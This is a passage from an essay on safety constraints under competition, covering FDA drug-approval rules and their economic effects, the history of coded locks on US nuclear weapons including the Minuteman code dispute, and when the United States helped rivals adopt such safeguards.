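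A patent lasts 20 years from filing, so a decade of testing can also use up much of the time a company has to sell a drug without competitors. The fixed cost of trials discourages work on rare diseases, where few patients share the expense. In 1983 Congress responded with the Orphan Drug Act, which gave companies seven years of market exclusivity and a 50 percent tax credit for clinical testing. By 1998 there were more than five times as many drugs for rare diseases as in 1979, while the number of other drugs had less than doubled. Danzon and Keuffel caution that some of the new orphan drugs also had large markets outside rare diseases and would probably have been developed without the Act.

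### Peltzman's estimate and the British comparison

The 1962 law applied to every company selling in the United States, so much of its burden fell on patients through higher prices and missing drugs. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure that burden by using the relationship between demand and new drugs before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports his finding that the law reduced the number of new chemical entities, compounds that nobody had marketed before, from 41 a year to 16.

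Peltzman then compared the value of the lost drugs with the money patients saved by not buying ineffective ones. The savings were small, because experts had classed few of the earlier drugs as ineffective. He concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases would have.

The main objection is that several other things changed at about the same time. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's model included only demand, so he attributed the entire unexplained fall to the law. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries during the 1950s. Better toxicology made testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted it voluntarily. Thalidomide also made doctors and manufacturers more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that this caution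 would have reduced the number of new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

The FDA also replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this. Most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline too, and drugs introduced in the previous five years fell from 20 percent of prescription drug sales in 1961 to 5.5 percent in 1971.

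Peltzman's way of measuring the benefits also has a problem. He relied partly on how well new drugs held their sales over time, assuming that buyers abandon a drug once experience shows it to be useless. The case for required trials is that buyers often can't learn this from experience. Peltzman's expert ratings avoid this problem, but they come from a time when few drugs had been through rigorous trials, so the experts may have been mistaken too.

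Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from that of the other causes. Scientific opportunities were similar in both countries, and thalidomide had frightened people in both, but Britain did not adopt the American requirement to prove that drugs worked. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened without the law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and other causes account for the rest of the American decline.

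Britain is an imperfect control because it introduced its own safety reviews after thalidomide, and British companies that hoped to sell in the United States had to meet American rules. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of regulation. On the other hand, new drugs per dollar measures research output, not health, so it would also fall if a law stopped companies from developing useless drugs.

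Mulligan returned to Peltzman's question using two more recent changes in FDA policy. In 2017 the agency began to approve more generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Generics suit the question because the FDA had already certified the originals, so barriers to the copies do little to protect patients from useless drugs. Generic approvals rose from 1,286 in the two years before the change to 1,754 in the next two. Relative to other prices, retail drug prices rose 3.7 percent in the first period and fell 1.5 percent in the second. Mulligan estimates that the gain to consumers exceeded the harm from weaker incentives to invent new drugs, although changes in public insurance may explain part of the fall in prices.

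The second change was the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, which Mulligan credits with enormous benefits for health and the economy. Both cases support Peltzman's view that regulatory delay can be very harmful. But neither tests the main requirement of the 1962 law, because the generics copied drugs that had already passed their trials, and the vaccines went through randomized trials with tens of thousands of participants.

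### Gains for large companies and losses for small ones

Any burden the law placed on the industry fell more heavily on smaller companies. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) again used Britain as a control and found that FDA regulation caused "devastating" losses of research productivity at smaller US drug companies. The largest companies lost only moderately, and higher sales from weaker competition apparently more than made up for it.

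A rule can help incumbents in this way without helping the industry. Suppose one large company sells $400 million of drugs a year and 20 small ones sell $30 million each, for a total of $1 billion. A new rule costs every company $5 million a year, which is about 1 percent of the large company's sales but 17 percent of a small one's, and ten of the small companies close. If the large company picks up $200 million of their $300 million in sales and nobody replaces the rest, its sales rise to $600 million while the industry's fall to $900 million. The remaining companies also spend $55 million a year on compliance. The large company could truthfully say it had prospered under the rule. Similarly, an established aircraft manufacturer may benefit from a type certificate that newcomers struggle to obtain.

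Danzon and Keuffel nevertheless describe thousands of small companies entering the industry over the two decades before their study. A small company can discover a drug, take it through early trials and then license it to a large company that pays for phase 3, the most expensive stage. Newcomers can therefore survive a high entry requirement if someone else will pay to meet it, although they give up part of the profit.

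### Why the FDA approves large companies' drugs faster

Large companies have also waited less time for FDA decisions. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested whether political influence explained this, and found no consistent link between faster approval and lobbying budgets or other signs of political power. They used data on 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000 and, unlike most earlier researchers, included drugs that the FDA had not approved.

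Familiarity explained 30 to 55 percent of the large companies' advantage. Approving a dangerous drug does lasting damage to the FDA's reputation, so its reviewers have reason to wait for more information when they are unsure. They know more about a company that has submitted many drugs, so they have less reason to wait. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, a familiar company can win approval faster even if its safety record is slightly below average.

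Being early to treat a disease also sped up approval. Patient groups press hard for the first effective treatment, and the pressure eases once they have one. After the FDA approved AZT for AIDS in 1987, it took longer to approve several later AIDS drugs, even though they were arguably better. Large companies were more often early, and this and familiarity together accounted for as much as 70 percent of their advantage.

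A newcomer with an equally good drug may therefore wait longer even if nobody at the FDA intends to favor its rivals. The rivals' advantage may also depend on how the agency operates. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Mary Olson that found the advantage had disappeared in more recent years.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for medical devices

Thomas's finding conflicts with one form of the argument that approval raises demand. If buyers trust the FDA, its approval should be worth most to small, unknown companies, and strict rules should encourage them to enter the market. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) tested this idea on medical devices.

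The FDA divides devices into three classes. The maker of a high-risk Class III device must run clinical trials, and the approval process costs $75 million on average. The maker of a Class II device usually only has to show that it is similar to one already on the market, which costs $24 million and takes about ten months. The maker of a low-risk Class I device only has to register its factory. The FDA has moved some types of device to a lower class, and Rogers compared these with similar types whose rules stayed the same. Patents on the devices that manufacturers had asked to move from Class III to Class II were already following a different trend, so Rogers left those moves out to avoid confusing cause and effect.

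When the FDA moved devices such as spinal implants from Class III to Class II, patents and applications for new devices rose by about 200 percent relative to the comparison groups. The number of companies entering the market for the first time rose tenfold, and innovation increased most among small and inexperienced companies. Prices of medical procedures using the devices fell by 40 percent, though this figure covers only five device types and one university hospital system. Injuries and deaths did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

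Moving devices such as ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I raised first-time entry by 200 percent and reduced reports of serious harm. Patents rose by 50 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant. Rogers attributes the fall in harm to lawsuits, because FDA approval often protects a manufacturer from claims over a design fault, and makers of Class I devices have no such protection. Large companies improved safety more than small ones, since a small company can escape a large claim through bankruptcy.

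These results are evidence against the confidence argument, at least for familiar products. More new companies entered the market even where the FDA had stopped reviewing devices before sale, so newcomers cannot have needed buyers' trust in that review. In Savage's cost formula, the threat of lawsuits raised D, a company's own loss from an accident, enough to replace the rule.

The study is weaker evidence about new drugs. The FDA chose devices that had been in use for years and that it had reason to think were fairly safe. Earlier regulation may have created much of the confidence that later entrants enjoyed. Only 13 changes from Class III to Class II met Rogers's criteria, so the study could have missed a real increase in harm. A court can also punish a maker of hospital beds more easily than a maker of useless pills, because a patient injured by a broken bed knows what caused the injury.

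### Early trials in China and Australia

A company that plans to sell a drug in the United States can still run its first human trials elsewhere. Georgetown University (2026) reports that the US share of the world's early-stage drug programs fell from about 48 percent in 2015 to 37 percent in 2024, while China's rose from 8 percent to 32 percent. The worldwide total grew by 82 percent, so the number of American programs still rose from about 5,000 to 7,100.

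The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats this as a competitive threat. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early trials, notes that China overtook the United States in share of phase 1 trials in 2021. In Australia, a trial can begin within 70 days of a company submitting its final plan. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) puts the time for a phase 1 trial at up to two years in the United States and nine months in China.

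Western companies also buy the results. HHS puts 2025 spending on licenses for Chinese drugs at more than $137 billion, though such totals usually include payments that companies will owe only if the drugs succeed. Chinese rules can allow trials to begin within 18 months of a drug's discovery, according to *HHS, responding to China’s rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner, 2026).

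Safety rules explain only part of the gap. The FDA has 30 days to object to a first human trial, which HHS describes as comparable to the time in China and Australia. Much of the American delay comes before and after that review. Companies often submit more data than the FDA needs because its requirements are unclear, and ethics reviews and hospital contracts can add as much as 13 months. The United States could remove much of this delay without giving up any protection for patients. But some of China's speed does involve a tradeoff. For certain advanced treatments, China allows trials led by individual researchers, which HHS says carry some risks to oversight and quality.

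China's rise also followed reforms that made its regulator work more like the American one. ITIF, a US technology think tank, reports in *China’s Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026) that the wait for permission to start human trials fell from 501 days to 87. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) examines the 2015 reform behind much of this change. It finds that trial applications surged in the drug categories where approval times improved, but the drugs became little more innovative.

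Demand may have contributed more than regulation to the growth in China's cancer trials. Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026), in *From Free Rider to Innovator*, attribute 43 percent of that growth to a 2016 change in public insurance, which began to cover innovative drugs in exchange for lower prices. They find that other government policies had only a minor effect. If they are right, looser American trial rules would not remove the main cause of the growth in China's trials.

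### Rivalry and the standard of evidence

Even so, in February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would normally accept one good trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two trials. As the law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains, Congress had allowed this since 1997, so only the agency's policy changed. But legal experts quoted in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* doubted whether the FDA could abandon the two-trial standard altogether.

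By the usual standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work in a trial. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 3, 40 of them work, and each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. One trial would pass 36 working drugs and one or two useless ones. Requiring success in two trials would pass about 32 working drugs and almost never a useless one. The second trial keeps out one or two useless drugs, but patients lose about four that work, and the trial takes time and money. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the useless drugs would do and how good the supporting evidence is.

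HHS included the one-trial policy in its June 2026 plan for regaining leadership in clinical research, so competition with China is now part of the official case for it. The same plan aims to cut 6 to 12 months from the preparation for a first human trial. Jensen (2026) reports in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials as Chinese competition* that by October the department was considering ending the traditional system of phases. In November BIO published its own proposals for faster drug development. Wu (2026) describes them in *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech’s ‘global leader’* as an effort to counter China's rise.

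Rivalry has also made the FDA stricter about foreign trials. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas* reports that senior officials promised closer scrutiny of foreign data after audits uncovered invented participants, false laboratory results and hidden side effects. Axios' *China's rise threatens the drug world's status quo* (2026) raises the separate problem that results from trials with only Chinese patients may not apply to Americans.

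National rivalry has thus made the rules for early trials a competitive disadvantage for the United States as a place to do research. An American drug company is less affected, because it can run early trials in Australia or license a drug from China. The requirement to prove that a drug works, by contrast, applies to every drug sold in the United States, wherever the company first tested it. Danzon and Keuffel put the American share of the world's drug revenue at almost half, which makes the requirement hard for a major company to avoid. Lowering it would help Chinese companies enter the American market as much as it helped American ones, and doctors would learn less from the approval of a drug from either country.

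## Nuclear weapon locks that left the weapon usable

In 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. No authority could regulate the nuclear powers as the FDA regulates drug companies, so the American armed forces took on a safety constraint that their main rival, the Soviet Union, did not have to accept. They still needed to be able to fight with the locked weapons.

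### Thin American custody in Europe

A government wants a nuclear weapon always to work when the proper authority orders its use, even after a surprise attack, and never to work otherwise. As Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), many measures that help with one demand put the other at risk, a conflict known as the always/never dilemma. For example, letting a crew arm a bomb in seconds keeps it ready for war but also makes it easier for a thief or a mutinous officer to use. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones, which can make the dilemma worse.

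By 1960 the safeguards against unauthorized use looked weak in Western Europe. NATO relied on nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion, and the United States had supplied bombs and warheads for its allies' aircraft and missiles, though American law required it to keep possession of them. Late that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At a German airfield they found an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

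At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), chairman Chet Holifield called this "just a token custody on our part". He feared espionage, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which allied officers seized the weapons. The committee met on September 18, a few weeks after gunmen fired on French President Charles de Gaulle's car, and Holifield worried about who might come to power if a later attempt succeeded.

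Loyal troops could also be a danger. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum that Kennedy received during the Berlin crisis of 1961, describes the concern of General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, that front-line units might fire their nuclear weapons rather than let the enemy destroy or capture them. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had argued that poor safeguards would make it harder to stop a conventional battle from escalating automatically into nuclear war. A lock could therefore give a president more choices during a war, as well as protect against theft before one.

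The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that Kennedy wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law". Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more of the weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were under way. This gave generals who wanted more nuclear weapons in Europe a reason to want the locks.

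### What a permissive action link does

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch that interrupts a circuit the weapon needs to arm, and it closes only when somebody enters the right number. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that this number is separate from the codes a president carries, which authorize an attack. Air force bases hold the numbers for the locks in encrypted form. A PAL is meant to stop people who are trying to set the weapon off, while other devices keep it from exploding in a fire or a plane crash.

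Some early locks were mechanical combination locks with three digits, so a person trying a new number every ten seconds would get through all 1,000 in less than three hours. Others were electromechanical switches with four digits. Engineers added them to existing wiring, and a skilled person with enough time might have worked around them. Locks like these mainly gave guards more time to respond.

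Later designers buried the lock deep inside the weapon and surrounded the vital parts with a protective skin, so that anyone who breaks through it ruins the weapon. Newer locks take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. If a weapon allowed ten attempts, someone guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000 of opening a six-digit lock and one in 100 billion of opening a twelve-digit one. Some locks accept several codes, which lets a commander release one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Bellovin, a computer security researcher who worked only from public documents, concludes that it does not appear possible to bypass the newest type.

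### Wiesner's five programs

Kennedy's order and the advice behind it appear in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The advice came from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, in a memorandum of May 29. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

- stop a deranged individual
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
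- prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle
- make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it by force

Existing safeguards already gave some protection against individuals. No available lock could fully prevent an organized group from seizing and using a weapon, since that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tampered with it. Wiesner expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against individuals and to deter unauthorized use by troops.

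The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, estimated the cost of five programs.

| Program | Weapons that would get locks | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
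| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Program III plus weapons for US forces in NATO, except those on US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Program IV plus US weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth program on June 6. Locks for all the allied weapons would have cost $10.2 million, so more than half of the money went toward locking weapons in American hands. The program's total cost was about 0.05 percent of annual US defense spending, then around $50 billion.

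The plan included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for a few soldiers to carry into battle, because the weapon's size and likely position at the front line made it especially difficult to equip with one.

Wiesner had to answer the objection that hastily built locks would make the weapons less reliable. He wrote that people now generally agreed they would not, because the equipment was so simple. A crew without the combination could not use its weapon, but Wiesner treated this as a problem of communication and management. Any level of command could hold the combination. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, making the weapon as ready as before.

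That last argument made the lock much easier to accept, but releasing the combination restored the old level of readiness only by removing the control the lock had added. If a commander released the combination early or permanently, the lock would do almost nothing.

### Lemnitzer's fear of an unusable weapon

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and soon to succeed Norstad in Europe, testified at the September hearing. He accepted that locks were useful in some places but doubted that they belonged on weapons that only Americans could reach. He said a device rushed into service could leave the armed forces "disarmed in effect." He expected communications to be tenuous in a nuclear war and did not want American troops to find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or a message had failed to arrive.

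The members of Congress largely agreed, although their own committee had recommended electronic locks after its 1960 tour. They wanted protection against saboteurs and spies in allied countries. Holifield thought locks on American ships would cause delay for no benefit, and the committee wanted operational experience before the government put locks on everything.

Kennedy's advisers also favored treating allied and American forces alike. The committee rejected this principle, citing a case in which the government decided not to assign a powerful type of weapon to allied alert units and also removed it from American units. A lock was less of a disadvantage because American units kept the weapon. Locking American weapons too made it harder for an ally to complain that the United States trusted only its own soldiers.

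Lemnitzer had good reason to worry about communications. Holifield recalled a base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad's headquarters. *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (Lemnitzer, 1962) reports that the secretary of defense had ordered a study of the communications between every nuclear site in Europe and the American headquarters. Headquarters also had orders to send simulated release messages at random, without warning, and report any failures. Making the locks safe to rely on therefore required communications work that the $23.4 million did not cover, although the forces needed better communications anyway.

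An example with invented numbers shows why the communications mattered more than the lock. Suppose a weapon works 95 percent of the time, its lock opens correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and in a war the code reaches the crew 80 percent of the time. Lock faults alone would lower the chance of having a working weapon from 95 to 94.9 percent, while missing codes alone would lower it to 76 percent.

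But an unlocked weapon doesn't help a crew that will fire only when ordered if the order never arrives. Wiesner pointed out that a code can travel wherever an order can. If the two arrive together, the lock doesn't change the missing 20 percent. It makes a large difference only to commanders who may fire without a new order.

Some commanders did have that authority. Feaver and Geers report that during the Cuban missile crisis, a month after the hearing, Norstad had prior permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, as many as seven senior commanders could launch nuclear weapons under certain conditions. The policy existed because an enemy might kill the president or cut communications with the forces. Blair (2014) describes secret studies which found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American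 leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders.

Advance permission works only if the commander also has the means to fire, so Feaver and Geers argue that technical barriers such as PALs must not block its use. A government can keep the locks and still grant advance permission by giving the codes to a few senior commanders. The locks then restrain the pilots, gun crews and guards below them, but the government must trust the commanders. Feaver and Geers report that the United States planned in 1976 to revoke at least some of these advance permissions, and the public does not know whether any remain.

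### Slow installation

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program the highest national priority. Sandia, the laboratory that developed the locks, had already built and demonstrated a new one in six weeks. Yet in July 1964, a month before Wiesner's estimated completion date, the Department of Defense (1964) sent Bundy a modified plan with requirements extending into 1966.

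Ten years later, engineers were still installing PALs. Bellovin reports that in 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey had none, and that the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over the weapons. The work took about two more years. In 1981 about half of the locks were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed only as a temporary measure for some bombs.

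Bellovin attributes the military's opposition to fears about reliability and to resentment at the suggestion that American soldiers could not be trusted. The developers had changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, which sounded less restrictive. In Bellovin's account, the generals accepted the locks because they could place locked weapons closer to the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The lock let a commander spread weapons out early in a crisis without giving up control of them. In this respect it increased both safety and readiness, which the Joint Chiefs had argued no single device could do.

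### The dispute over the Minuteman code

Kennedy's order applied to weapons for NATO, so it did not cover the Minuteman, a long-range nuclear missile that the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off deciding whether to lock the missile until they had a feasibility report. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time, later recalled personally making sure that the missiles got locks.

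Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, gave McNamara a different account. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) writes that the missiles had locks, but Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command in charge of them, had set every code to eight zeros. SAC worried more about the locks delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorized launch. Crews had instructions to check that every digit was still zero. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

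The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked the military whether the launch code had really been eight zeros. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply, which denied that such a code had ever "been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM". According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, the military also said that a crew must first unlock the missile, and that two separate launch control centers must then command it to fire, using codes that the centers do not store.

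Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The technical manual in force in 1973 gives eight zeros as the setting for the code switches "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had a step for a crew member to turn a switch that unlocked the missile, but no step for entering a new code. A manual from March 1978 includes that step. Blair also quotes SAC's official history for 1977, according to which SAC had to remove the unlocking code from the control centers and then install a panel that worked only after a code arrived with the launch order.

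The Air Force could reply that a setting for normal conditions does not prove what crews would have used in a war. Against this, Blair relies on the missing step in the checklist and former crews' memories. But the SAC history makes the exact digits less important. If SAC had to remove the code from the control centers in 1977, crews had previously worked in the same room as the code meant to restrain them. The military's description of codes stored elsewhere fits the system after 1977.

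Even with the code set to eight zeros, one officer could not start a war, because a launch also required two people to turn keys and crews in a second control center to act. Blair says, however, that crews routinely broke the rule requiring two alert people by taking turns sleeping.

SAC finally adopted a real code partly because of those naps. It wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant that each crew would be on duty more often. SAC decided to let one crew member sleep during a shift, so it needed another barrier against a launch by the one who stayed awake. The code provided that barrier and so helped SAC save money. Blair's 2004 column mentions the change right after describing his own warnings about terrorists, but the SAC history he published later points to staffing.

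### Submarines and British practice

The US Navy resisted these locks for longer. Its missiles at sea were far from allied troops, and a thief could hardly reach them. Messages to a submerged submarine can also be slow, about one bit a minute on one system, so it was more dangerous for a crew to lack the unlock code. Instead of locks, the Navy relied on procedures that required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew.

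Submarines remained exempt until 1991, when a commission under President George H. W. Bush decided to extend coded controls to them, and all submarine missiles had the controls by 1997, according to World Socialist Web Site (2007), which cites the BBC. The article misdates Kennedy's original order, but Bellovin also gives 1997 for the submarines. Bellovin calls the new equipment a "use control system", which apparently restricts the launch of a missile, whereas a PAL locks the warhead itself. NTI (2026), a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, summarizes the government's review of nuclear fail-safe measures and reports that the review identified coded control devices as an area for improvement.

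The Navy's exemption lasted almost thirty years after Kennedy's order. The Navy had a reasonable case that the original danger, foreign troops beside American bombs, did not exist on submarines. But its procedures depended on the crew, so they offered less protection if most of the crew agreed to disobey or an officer persuaded them that a false order was real.

In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, recommended permissive action links (PALs) for the country's nuclear weapons. The Royal Navy objected that it would be insulting to suggest that its senior officers might defy clear orders. A BBC investigation, cited by the World Socialist Web Site, found that Britain still had no PALs in 2007 and described it as the only nuclear power without such a safeguard.

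British ministers have said little about such controls. In Hansard's *HC Deb 09 November 1978 vol 957 c333W* (1978), the defense secretary was asked whether submarines had mechanisms to stop a commander from firing alone, and replied that "existing stringent measures" kept the weapons under political control. In Hansard's *HL Deb 07 March 1995 vol 562 c18WA* (1995), a minister was asked whether Britain's American-made Trident missiles would have PALs. The minister declined to discuss the details but called the deterrent "fully operationally independent".

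The British approach has a serious argument behind it. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, explains that Britain's nuclear communications now serve only deterrence by missile submarines, and that they include backup systems and several ways to send a message. Even so, one attack on London could destroy the whole government, so each prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if that happens. A lock that needed a code from London could make those letters useless, and a code kept aboard would offer less protection against the crew. Britain accepted more risk of unauthorized use to reduce the risk that its only nuclear force would fail after a surprise attack.

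### Why the United States could afford the lock

The lock cost very little, and a locked bomb could destroy the same target as an unlocked one, from the same aircraft. If Kennedy had instead removed the weapons from Europe, the United States would have been safer from theft but would have had fewer forces to use against a Soviet attack. The lock could help the Soviet Union only if it cut off the codes before American commanders released them.

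Commanders could also relax the constraint in a crisis, as Wiesner had stressed. This made the worst outcome less likely, but only if someone released the codes before communications failed. The safety benefit also depended on the people who held the codes. If Blair is right, SAC gave up that benefit at the Minuteman silos for about fifteen years while presidents believed they had it.

The president's own interests probably mattered as much as the low cost. A president has the most to lose when someone else decides to use a nuclear weapon, and the lock strengthened presidential control over both allies and generals. Kennedy did not need Soviet agreement to install the locks, though the United States later offered to share PAL ideas with other nuclear states, including the Soviet Union. In terms of Savage's formula for airlines, the person who could order the prevention already faced a very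 high private loss from an accident.

The services that had to use the locks did not see the same balance of benefits and drawbacks. They accepted locks fastest where the locks brought something they wanted, such as more weapons near the front or smaller missile crews. The forces in Europe gained such an advantage as soon as locks became the way to end Kennedy's halt on new deployments, and SAC gained one in 1977. It is hard to identify any competitive advantage for the Navy, which was the last to accept coded controls.

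### What no war has tested

No government has had to send PAL codes to its forces during a nuclear war, so nobody knows how many codes would arrive after the first explosions, or how many crews would have working weapons. Peacetime drills can find faults such as a broken telephone line but cannot reproduce the loss of a capital. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) argues that the US military's methods for estimating the reliability of its nuclear command procedures may give commanders false confidence.

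It is hard to judge how much permissive action links (PALs) have contributed to the "never" half of the requirement, that a weapon never be used without authorization. The public record contains no confirmed case in which a PAL stopped someone who was trying to set off a weapon. No unauthorized nuclear explosion has ever occurred, even between 1945 and 1962, when American weapons had no PALs. American submarines went without coded controls for another three decades, and no crew fired a missile on its own. Sentries, personnel screening and the two-person rule could account for much of that record. The locks matter most if one of those safeguards fails. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 incidents involving its nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, some of which were deliberate violations of the safety rules.

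## Getting rivals to accept the same constraint

Kennedy could put locks on American nuclear weapons without Soviet agreement, but those locks could not stop a Soviet officer from firing a missile. When no single authority can impose a rule on everyone, a state that wants its rival to accept a safety constraint has to help the rival adopt it or bargain for it.

### Why a state may want a safer enemy and still refuse to help

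An accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans, and the war that followed would have killed many more. In Savage's cost formula, the United States would have borne part of the loss from a Soviet accident, so it had a selfish reason to help prevent one. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give this as one of several reasons for rivals to work together, along with reducing the chance of escalation through misunderstanding and sharing the cost of very expensive projects.

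Helping is also risky for both sides. Explaining how a lock works may show the rival how to defeat it. The rival may have to reveal its weapon designs to get useful advice, and it may suspect that the foreign equipment contains a hidden off switch.

A rival with safer technology may also take bolder risks. American generals accepted permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, partly because they could then place the weapons closer to the front. A rival with good locks might do the same.

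Whether helping a rival is worthwhile depends on how strongly the rival responds. As an invented example, suppose a country faces a 1 percent chance per decade of an accidental launch by its rival and a 2 percent chance of a deliberate attack, and either would do the same harm. The country gives its rival locks that cut the accident risk to 0.5 percent, and the rival then keeps more missiles ready to fire. If this raises the risk of attack to 2.3 percent, the total risk falls from 3 to 2.8 percent. If it raises the risk of attack to 2.7 percent, the total rises to 3.2 percent and the country is less safe than before.

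### Ding's four cases

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States gave such help. It compares four cases using archives and 20 interviews.

| Country | Period | Type of safeguard | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Simple | Shared the basic ideas behind PALs |
| China | 1990s | Complex | Withheld them |
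| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared them |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld them |

Ding's explanation is that a rival can copy a simple safeguard from the idea alone, while sharing a complex one requires trust and close technical work. The idea of an early PAL was simply to put a coded switch in the arming circuit and keep the code somewhere else. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described American safeguards in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Soviet engineers could design their own switch without seeing an American weapon or letting an American see theirs.

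Later PALs sit deep inside the warhead, so an adviser has to know a good deal about the warhead to say where the lock should go and whether it could fail. Much of that knowledge comes from experience and is hard to write down, so engineers from both sides have to work together for a long time. That gives each side many chances to learn something the other wants to hide.

American and Russian weapons scientists accepted the same constraints after the Cold War. They agreed on security rules in advance and exchanged procedures and general methods instead of weapon designs. They also had a common enemy, since a thief who stole a Russian warhead could threaten either country.

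China had far less of this shared history. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the failure to share with China and Pakistan partly to the lack of earlier contact between experts, even though other circumstances favored sharing. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, does describe visits between Los Alamos and Chinese scientists from the late 1970s, mostly about basic physics and energy. Harold Agnew, who had toured the NATO bases in 1960, later became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. He took home rocks for Los Alamos to analyze, because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there carried shock waves from explosions.

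Agnew's hosts agreed to this, but it shows why governments are suspicious of friendly visits. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory exchanges begun in 1994 ended. Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos and a longtime supporter of such exchanges, rejects the view that China's program succeeded mainly through theft, and credits cooperation with helping China build a modern nuclear regulator and better protect its nuclear material. But China is also becoming a near-equal of the United States in nuclear weapons, so help with safety did not keep China weak.

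Official contact has since broken down again. The two countries opened a nuclear security training center near Beijing ten years ago, but NTI reports that strategic competition has derailed government talks on the subject. Experts from both countries met unofficially at the center in July 2026.

The United States paid for security around Pakistan's nuclear weapons but did not provide the locks. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million on this security, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment to detect nuclear material. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might let the United States disable their weapons. According to RAND, American officials feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

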